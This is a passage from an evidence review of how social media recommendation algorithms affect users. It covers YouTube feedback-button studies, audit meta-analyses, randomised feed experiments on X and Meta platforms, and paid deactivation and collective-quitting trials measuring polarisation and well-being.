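Data donation lets researchers observe many real users at once. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, used it for Mozilla to test whether YouTube users can get rid of recommendations they don't want. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggested video. The extension randomly assigned them to groups. In some groups the button secretly pressed one of YouTube's own controls, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested", while in the control group it did nothing. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that its 22,722 participants received about 568 million recommendations in under seven months.

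Research assistants compared the videos each person had rejected with that person's later recommendations and counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to a rejected video. Tubefilter (2022) reports a bad-recommendation rate of 39% in the control group and 35% for people whose button sent "Not interested" feedback, a reduction of about a tenth. Tubefilter describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla counted pairs of videos from a high-risk selection, so the figure doesn't mean that 39% of all recommendations were bad.

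Liu and colleagues tested the same controls in the third step of their audit. The table sets their results beside Mozilla's:

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's homepage share (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
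| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies roughly agree on "Don't recommend channel", but "Not interested" came last in Mozilla's study and first in the audit. Several differences in design could explain this. The test accounts had up to 40 chances to press the button and did nothing else, whereas the volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each on average and may have gone on watching similar ones. Mozilla counted recommendations beside videos as well as on the homepage, and in the audit no control significantly reduced the topic beside videos. The audit's percentages also come from small numbers, because only five accounts tried each method on each topic.

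The later audit only partly confirms Mozilla's finding. Persistent use of "Not interested" can clear a topic from the homepage, but Mozilla's experiment is better evidence of what happens when people use the buttons in ordinary life, and it found a small effect. YouTube told Gizmodo, "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," because doing so might create echo chambers, but in the later audit the "Not interested" button removed almost all of three topics and most of the fourth.

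A control also helps only if users know it exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of YouTube users did not know about "Not interested". Among people who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. They rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for "Don't recommend channel".

In the two-selves model, a button lets the reflective self give a clear answer, but that answer is of little use if the feed gives it less weight than the next hour of viewing.

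### The record across 151 audits

A single audit often covers one topic on one platform. *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combined 151 audits from 33 studies, more than half of them of YouTube. A recommendation was counted as bad if it was potentially harmful, whether through misinformation, extremism, discrimination or risks to children or mental health. On average, the audits found that 10.1% of recommendations were bad. The median was lower, at 5.9%, because a few audits with very high rates raised the average.

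They also compared what followed harmful and beneficial starting points:

| Starting point | Bad recommendations | Good recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad content | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Good content | 3.3% | 37.5% |

Bad content led to bad recommendations about three times as often as good content did, which is evidence of a harmful loop. The beneficial loop was larger, and more than a third of recommendations after good content were also good. Good recommendations were more common than bad ones even after bad content, but the two columns come from different sets of audits, and the second covers only 50.

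The evidence for the harmful loop is also weaker than the table suggests. The difference is statistically significant only when four audits from one study are excluded. Those audits followed autoplay from children's channels to videos not made for children. With them included, good content led to bad recommendations 9.5% of the time. Hilbert and colleagues argue that a children's channel on ordinary YouTube is not safe enough to count as a good starting point. But parents may well think it is, and the excluded audits concern children, the users least able to protect themselves.

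If the 10.5% rate applied at every step, someone who started with harmful content and picked recommendations at random would have about one chance in 860 of getting three more harmful items in a row. Long rabbit holes would then be rare, but real users do not pick at random, and on TikTok the rate rose as the accounts kept rewatching. An average across audits also cannot rule out a rapid rise in harmful recommendations for a small group of users.

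The 10.1% average also doesn't estimate what the public sees, because auditors look where they expect trouble. Several searched for terms such as "flat earth". Hilbert and colleagues argue for a public regulator by comparing the average with the share of food samples that inspectors find defective. The comparison is a useful reminder that a defect is only a potential harm. But inspectors have agreed definitions of mould, while the studies behind the average define harm in many different ways.

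### Audits run by language models

Amnesty's automated accounts missed many relevant videos because they could only match words. Language models can interpret more of what appears on the screen. The 2026 audit of polarising topics on TikTok used one to identify each video's topic and stance from its description, hashtags, transcript and on-screen text.

Other teams let the model control how the account behaves. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents whose personas come from survey data, so that researchers don't have to rely on a model to invent, say, a conservative pensioner. The team compares runs of the same persona, reasoning that the model's biases will cancel out. If those biases add five percentage points of political posts to both feeds, subtracting one feed's share from the other's removes them. This works only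 when the bias is equal in both runs. If the model responds too strongly to the one thing the researchers changed, the comparison would still exaggerate the difference.

*PersonaAct* (2026) uses recordings from consenting people to build agents that imitate individual viewers of short videos. This could reduce reliance on invented scripts if the people who share recordings resemble those who don't.

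Audit results go out of date even when the test accounts are more realistic. *PersonaAct* cites a study of earlier TikTok audits whose title refers to "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings". Platforms retrain their models constantly, so the feed an audit describes may no longer exist when the audit is published. This makes Amnesty's second TikTok investigation, two years after its first, valuable. But Amnesty changed the country, the language and much of the method, so comparing the percentages from the two investigations cannot show whether the feed had become safer.

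## Experiments that change real users' feeds

Test accounts have no moods or opinions, so researchers measure a feed's effects on people by randomly assigning volunteers to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. Most of the large experiments have focused on politics, especially affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to above 54% of it.

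### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's engagement proxy by asking people whether they wanted the tweets it selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and Twitter's data service supplied the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The study did not change anyone's everyday feed, so it compares the content of two feeds and people's immediate reactions to the tweets.

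The chronological list takes account of whom people chose to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will find anger in both lists, and only the extra anger in the ranked list can be due to the algorithm. These are some of the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
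| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 SD each), and they left readers feeling worse about the opposing party (by 0.17 SD).

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Overall, then, the engagement ranking did better on both engagement and stated preference, although the preference was very slight. For political tweets, it probably did better on engagement but worse on stated preference, and this kind of reversal makes a proxy hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. The reversal is only probable because Twitter's tests measured time on the whole feed, not time spent on political tweets.

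Milli and colleagues expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to what makes them feel good. Instead, readers felt all four emotions more strongly. Retention tests had evidently not screened out the tweets that made people angry.

The team then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want it, and the feed kept the ten highest scorers. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the opposing political side.

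A user's feed of twenty tweets might include four attacks on the user's own party and four on the opposing party. If the user wants to see only the attacks on the opposing party, ranking by stated preference halves the hostility in the feed. But the user still sees as much contempt for opponents and no longer sees the opponents' criticism. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between a feed ranked by stated preference and Twitter's own feed in how users felt about either party. They contrast their result with research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may therefore favor their own political side partly by considered choice and not only on impulse.

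When two tweets had equal scores, the team ranked the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. It also added a value judgement to the ranking that did not come from the user, which Facebook's engineers had tried to avoid.

All these simulated feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could choose from many more tweets, which might include civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

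Stated preferences for single posts are also narrower than the values people hold. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and examined how these related to the posts X amplified. They trace the feed's misalignment to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, a more accurate model of engagement would reproduce the problem.

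### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a ranked feed changes people's views over time. It used a setting X offered in 2023 that let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The team randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks that summer. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

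About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological feed. Random assignment therefore showed the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and on in the second.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD* | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD* | +0.04 SD |
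| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD* | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD* | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25% called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seemed to account for the changes, while Democrats' views seemed to have hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

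A shortage of participants does not explain why switching the algorithmic feed off had no effect, since that comparison included 3,759 people and the comparison that found effects included 1,206. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to whom people follow. When they recorded the first 100 posts in each type of feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts only 3% more common. The algorithmic feed also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

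People who switched to the algorithm started following some of the conservative activists it showed them. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts they had followed, so switching it off could have no measurable effect even if the algorithm had already changed their views.

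Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed value control more than others do and react differently to political posts. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education, race and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. X's owner might have wanted this, or the ranking might have promoted whatever drew responses. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, which fits the second explanation. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. A change of political opinion also isn't a loss of well-being, and whether it is harmful depends on how it came about.

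### Reordering feeds without the platform's permission

Gauthier and colleagues could only compare the feeds that X offered. To test a feed of their own, researchers have usually needed the platform's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), points out that companies rarely give it. The commentary discusses a way around this obstacle that Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues developed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

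Participants installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. If a post had at least four of these features, the server could move it. The extension then displayed the reordered feed, with a delay of about three seconds on first opening.

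The experiment ran during the American presidential campaign in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with no changes, some participants spent seven days with hostile posts pushed far down their feeds, and others spent seven days with extra hostile posts added. Each group had its own control group. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports these effects on a scale from 0 to 100:

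| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

A two-point change is small for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that dislike between the American parties took about three years to grow by that much. Participants' expectations probably did not produce the result, because three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X and most of the rest guessed wrongly about what had changed.

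It is odd, though, that the two treatments had effects of similar size. One removed 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, while the other increased them by 23%. At the average rates before the experiment, that is roughly 15 fewer posts a day compared with 4 more. If each post had a similar effect, the first treatment should have changed feelings nearly four times as much. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for such a difference. The true effects after the experiment could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to between four and five points, so their direction is more certain than their size.

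Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement, and they suggest that platforms could demote hostile posts with little downside. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96%, and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74%. If real, these are falls of about 16% and 38%. The experiment was too small to distinguish them from chance, so the lack of a significant change would reassure a company only if a much larger test confirmed it.

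The hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts, which counts against the idea that ranking by engagement specifically promotes hostility. But political posts got more engagement than nonpolitical posts. Since a third of the political posts people saw were hostile, a ranking that promotes political posts would also show people more hostile posts.

### Five rankings tested for six months

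A week is too short to show whether such effects last, but the same browser technique made a longer test possible. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) describes a competition for better ranking algorithms that a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched that year. Teams submitted 21 entries. According to the challenge's list of finalists, their methods included adding credible news, demoting toxic posts, increasing diversity and "bridging", which usually means promoting posts that appeal to people on opposing sides.

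The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five winning rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, according to the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They assigned 9,386 desktop users either to a control group or to one of the five rankings, each of which changed the feeds on all three platforms at once. The challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 SD on average. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale.

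The announcement's title is only partly right about engagement. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. Companies might accept losses of 12 to 22 seconds a day in return for a public benefit. Participants with the new rankings also reported more negative experiences on social media, which is surprising because the feeds were designed to be kinder.

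Averaging across five rankings gives a fair estimate of what such proposals generally achieve, but it may combine a ranking that works well with others that do nothing.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics had worked with Meta on an earlier set of experiments during the 2020 American election. In the best known, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed. The treatment lasted from 24 September to 23 December.

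Participants with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with the algorithmic feed. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that the algorithmic group spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while the chronological group spent 37% more. The chronological feeds contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also contained fewer posts with uncivil language and more from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

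Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by a third. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, removing reshares meant users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but more uncivil content.

Cunningham (2023), written a week after the experiments were published, pointed out that they could rule out only effects on polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD. Many readers nevertheless took the results to mean that algorithms have no effect on polarisation. Affective polarisation in the United States had grown by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or 0.03 SD a year. Participants had spent about six weeks on the altered feeds, on average, when they answered the survey. An effect that added a full year's growth in polarisation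 in six weeks would therefore have been barely detectable.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's effect was also 0.03 SD. This is compatible with the earlier null results, because the 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect of that size.

### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranking, but that ranking changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Journalists and a congressional committee had already reported such measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the measures might have affected the results in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

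A separate set of Facebook data covers views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. From election day in November 2020 until early March 2021, the share of these views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual. The experiment overlapped with this period for 51 of its 91 days.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain about half of that gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. If the measures had removed 24% of such posts throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, a gap of 22%. This probably overstates the measures' influence, since they covered only part of the period. The calculation therefore suggests that the usual algorithm still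 showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues counted articles from outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users whom Facebook had flagged at least twice. Bagchi and colleagues also could not separate the effects of Meta's measures from those of other events. They think a surge of election rumours would have hidden some of the decline and made their estimate too low.

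Bagchi and colleagues' criticism applies less directly to polarisation. If the emergency measures made the ordinary feed milder than usual, the experiment's comparison with the chronological feed may have missed an effect that the ordinary feed normally has. They raise this possibility but have no data on attitudes to test it.

The original team replied in *Science*. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they agreed that their results apply only to the ranking Facebook used at the time, and said their paper had warned that a different ranking might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not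 discussed them much.

Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. Its role is still disputed. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two members of the academic team, share the concern about corporate power over data but reject the charge that such research gave industry partners control over how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

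The problem matters even without proof of bad faith. Meta had good reasons to act against false claims about an election. But platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance, so a company that knows it is under study could improve its feed until the study ends. Bagchi and colleagues report that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Independent experiments reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. X could have changed its algorithm during either of the experiments on its feed, and the researchers might not have known.

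### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The two experiments that replaced a whole ranking with a chronological feed, on Meta's platforms in 2020 and on X in 2023, found no detectable change in affective polarisation. Researchers found small effects when they chose posts for their hostility or tested rankings designed to reduce conflict.

This pattern makes sense if the content of a feed matters more than whether an algorithm orders it. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook some of those changes could have offset others. More political posts and more untrustworthy sources might have increased polarisation, while less abuse and more posts from moderate friends might have reduced it. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, changed one kind of post and left most of the feed unchanged.

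The experiments still conflict on other political attitudes, which changed on X but not on Meta's platforms. The accounts that people follow may explain part of the difference. The 2020 participants were already using algorithmic feeds, so that experiment resembles the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off, and neither found an effect. Researchers have not tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users, few of whom have avoided it long enough to take part.

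The platforms and periods also differ. X's feed in 2023 favoured conservative posts, and its users go there for politics more than users of other networks do. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok", as quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, the American Association for the Advancement of Science's news release on the browser experiment. Even a single platform may not stay comparable over time. Nobody can now repeat the election experiment on the Instagram feed it tested because, as Munger observes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Instagram began to rely much more heavily on recommendations in 2021, after the experiment had ended.

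More generally, all these experiments changed individual feeds in an otherwise unchanged network, so they may not show the effect of changing everyone's feed. Suppose a person's own feed adds 1 point to their dislike of the other party, and each of ten friends, influenced by their own feeds, adds another 0.3 points. Changing only that person's feed would remove 1 point, while changing everyone's would remove 4. Such experiments also miss any change in what publishers and parties post, like the one that followed Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula.

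Cunningham guesses that such factors, together with years of exposure, could make the total effect of social media on polarisation 10 or 20 times larger than the effects these experiments can measure. But he doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarisation in the United States had been growing for two decades before social media existed, it grew fastest among groups that used the internet least, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent rise. A large total effect is therefore compatible with the small experimental results, but those results are not evidence for it.

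### Political outcomes and well-being

Few of the outcomes measured in these experiments concern well-being:

| Study | Political outcomes | Outcomes closer to well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Partisanship, hostility, feelings about each party | Emotions after each tweet, whether the user wanted it |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy priorities, views on current events, polarisation | Life satisfaction |
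| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | Anger, sadness, calm and excitement |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Polarisation | Negative experiences on social media |
| Guess and colleagues | Polarisation, political knowledge, other attitudes | None among the main results |

Life satisfaction is the broadest of these measures, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on it. It was 0.03 SD lower among people who switched to the algorithm, but the published figures imply that the true effect could plausibly range from an improvement of about 0.04 SD to a decline of about 0.10 SD. A decline of that size would be nearly as large as the political effects the experiment detected, so the result rules out a large loss of well-being over seven weeks but not a modest one.

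The emotional effects that Piccardi and colleagues found are clearer but brief. Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but a survey after the experiment found no significant change in how often they remembered feeling those emotions on social media that week. Brief anger may do little harm to someone who scrolls for ten minutes a day but more to someone who scrolls for four hours, and an average does not show that difference.

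Users' stated preferences are a separate measure from their mood. A user may want to see upsetting news about a war because staying informed matters more to them than feeling calm. Ranking by stated preference would respect that choice and show the news, which ranking by mood would hide.

Detecting modest effects on well-being would require much larger experiments. Researchers would need about 35,000 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 SD, although adjusting for each person's answers from before the experiment can reduce that number considerably. A platform's live tests easily reach that size, but outside researchers must recruit and pay every participant. The Center for Human-Compatible AI put the cost of testing a single ranking at about $50,000.

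## Measuring well-being with surveys and breaks from social media

Researchers who survey people about a feed's effect on their well-being have to choose what to ask. The experiments on X's feed measured mood and life satisfaction, but researchers can also ask about clinical symptoms or what people prefer on reflection. These measures can give conflicting results, even for the same person.

### Five measures of one user

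Suppose that Maya, an invented 19-year-old student, watches short videos for two hours every night.

| Measure | Question | Maya's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How do you feel right now? (asked while she scrolls) | 7 out of 10, a point above her usual evening |
| Satisfaction with a session | Was this worth your time? | 4 out of 5 |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? | 7 out of 10, the same as last year |
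| Clinical symptoms | How often in the past two weeks have you had each of these nine symptoms of depression? | 11 out of 27, up from 6 |
| Reflective preference | You watched for 60 hours last month. How many would you have chosen? | 20 |

All of these answers are accurate. The videos cheer Maya up, but she sleeps less when she watches late, and poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating all count as symptoms on the standard depression questionnaire. Doctors often treat a score of 10 or more as a reason to look further. Her satisfaction with life depends mostly on her friends, family and studies, so it hardly changes. A company that asked only the first two questions would conclude that its feed was good for her.

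Stray and colleagues argue that informed, retrospective judgements are better than immediate ones. They suggest showing people a summary of their recommendations and usage over the past month, giving them time to think about it, and then asking how well it matches their goals. Some technology companies have used versions of this idea, called "the regret test". Lerman wants researchers to combine such questions with direct measures of well-being, because the two can differ. For example, Maya might decide on reflection that the videos were worth the lost sleep.

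### Paying people to quit

Much of the randomised evidence on social media and well-being comes from studies that pay people to leave a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow and two co-authors, reports results from 1,637 people. Leaving Facebook improved well-being, with the largest gains among people who had felt worst at the start.

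Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, reused much of that design with 19 times as many people. In the autumn of 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. The team randomly chose 27% of those willing to leave for $25 a week and offered them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The rest received $25 to leave for only the first week. Because both groups were asked to quit for a time, expectations alone were less likely to cause a difference between them. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

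Some people in the six-week group went back early. On any given day, 15–20% of them used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The team therefore scaled up the difference between the groups:

Effect of quitting = difference in emotional state / share of usual use that the larger offer removed

The offer reduced Facebook use by 87%. The published figures imply a difference of about 0.052 SD between the groups, and dividing this by 0.87 gives the reported effect of 0.060 SD.

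| Outcome | Quitting Facebook | Quitting Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| New position of someone who began in the middle | Above 52.4% of people | Above 51.6% of people |
| Time on the platform | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Total time on phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No significant change |

These effects are small. Averaged over the three emotions and the two platforms, they are equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A review of 419 trials found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Quitting Facebook achieved about 22% of that improvement and quitting Instagram about 15%, although the paper swaps these two percentages.

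The Facebook effect is fairly certain to lie between about 0.03 and 0.09 standard deviations. The Instagram effect is less certain. The team registered 61 outcomes in advance, most of them political, and about three would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. After an adjustment for this, the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant.

Seven earlier experiments had found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, but their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the highest came from a study of 140 people. The larger study also has biases, which may work in opposite directions. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it, and it excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. If those people value the platforms most, the study overstates how much quitting would help the average user. But some participants answered the last survey up to two weeks after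 their accounts were restored, so their answers about the "past four weeks" covered up to two weeks of ordinary use, which may make the benefit look smaller than it was.

Newer studies have tried milder changes. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers told young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Across more than 870 people, this did not improve mental health. But the vast majority of those given a limit exceeded it, so the experiments are better evidence about the advice than about the effects of following it. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by paying participants to comply and checking compliance in Meta's records.

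*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* measured depression, anxiety, insomnia and loneliness in people aged 18 to 24 before and after an optional week off social media. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) reports that they felt better, but that several psychologists thought the study had limited value because it had no randomly assigned control group. People who choose a break may expect it to help, and they may choose it in a bad week and recover anyway.

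### Why quitting doesn't test the ranking

Someone who quits Instagram loses friends' photographs, comments, advertisements and notifications as well as the ranked feed, so a trial of quitting measures the combined effect of losing them all. Suppose contact with friends raises a user's well-being by 0.10 SD and a badly chosen ranking lowers it by 0.04 SD. Quitting would then lower the user's well-being by 0.06 SD, and the trial would seem to show that the platform does no harm, even though a better ranking would improve well-being.

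The result also depends on what people do instead. The participants who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Allcott and colleagues therefore compared Instagram mainly with its competitors, most of which also rank by predicted engagement. If all these feeds did equal harm, the experiment would have found no effect.

A platform can also do harm without a ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin on Facebook, which reached different American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook arrived, even though Facebook had no news feed then. Comparison with other students may have been enough to cause the decline. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the same app and change only the order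 of posts.

### Paying for everyone to quit

Both kinds of experiment change one person's use while their friends carry on as before. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked what people would choose if everyone around them stopped too. They describe the experiment, which involved more than 1,000 American college students, in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

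Students first stated the smallest payment they would accept to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told them a computer would later draw a random offer, which they would receive only if it met their price. This gives students a reason to answer honestly, because one who would accept $40 but asks for $60 would miss an offer of $50.

The students then priced two other situations. In one, the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to leave. In the other, all participants would leave, themselves included. These are the average values that current users placed on keeping access for four weeks:

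| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| Fewer others use it | $39 | $37 |
| The alternative is that everyone leaves | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean the average user would pay for a shutdown. In that last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform.

If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, and being the only one to leave must be worth $55 less, or −$79. The user stays because −$24 is better than −$79. A measure based only on the choice to leave alone would record a $55 benefit for someone who would be $24 better off if the app disappeared. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who wished a platform gone why they kept using it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those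 on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

In the two-selves model, users who get nothing from an app eventually leave, which acts as a safeguard. A trap undermines this safeguard because users stay even when the app's existence makes them worse off. A company could then raise retention by making life harder for people who leave.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, only 33% said outright that they would prefer a world without it. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay for a shutdown. Bursztyn and colleagues see this as evidence that users make non-users worse off, but some students may simply disapprove of the app or think it is bad for their friends. College students may also fear exclusion more than older adults do. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students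 wanted a world without it. Some members of the team have a commercial interest in collective breaks from social media, having founded a company, Nomo, that organises them.

### The dispute over adolescents

The debate about social media and mental health has been fiercest over teenagers. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others blame smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. Lerman notes that reviews consistently link heavier use to worse mental health. Allcott and colleagues calculate that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

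The best experimental evidence for this side comes from their own trial. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the effect in any other group, and chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. But the team had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the age and gender groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, the people who gained most were over 35, which does not fit a simple account in which young people are the most vulnerable.

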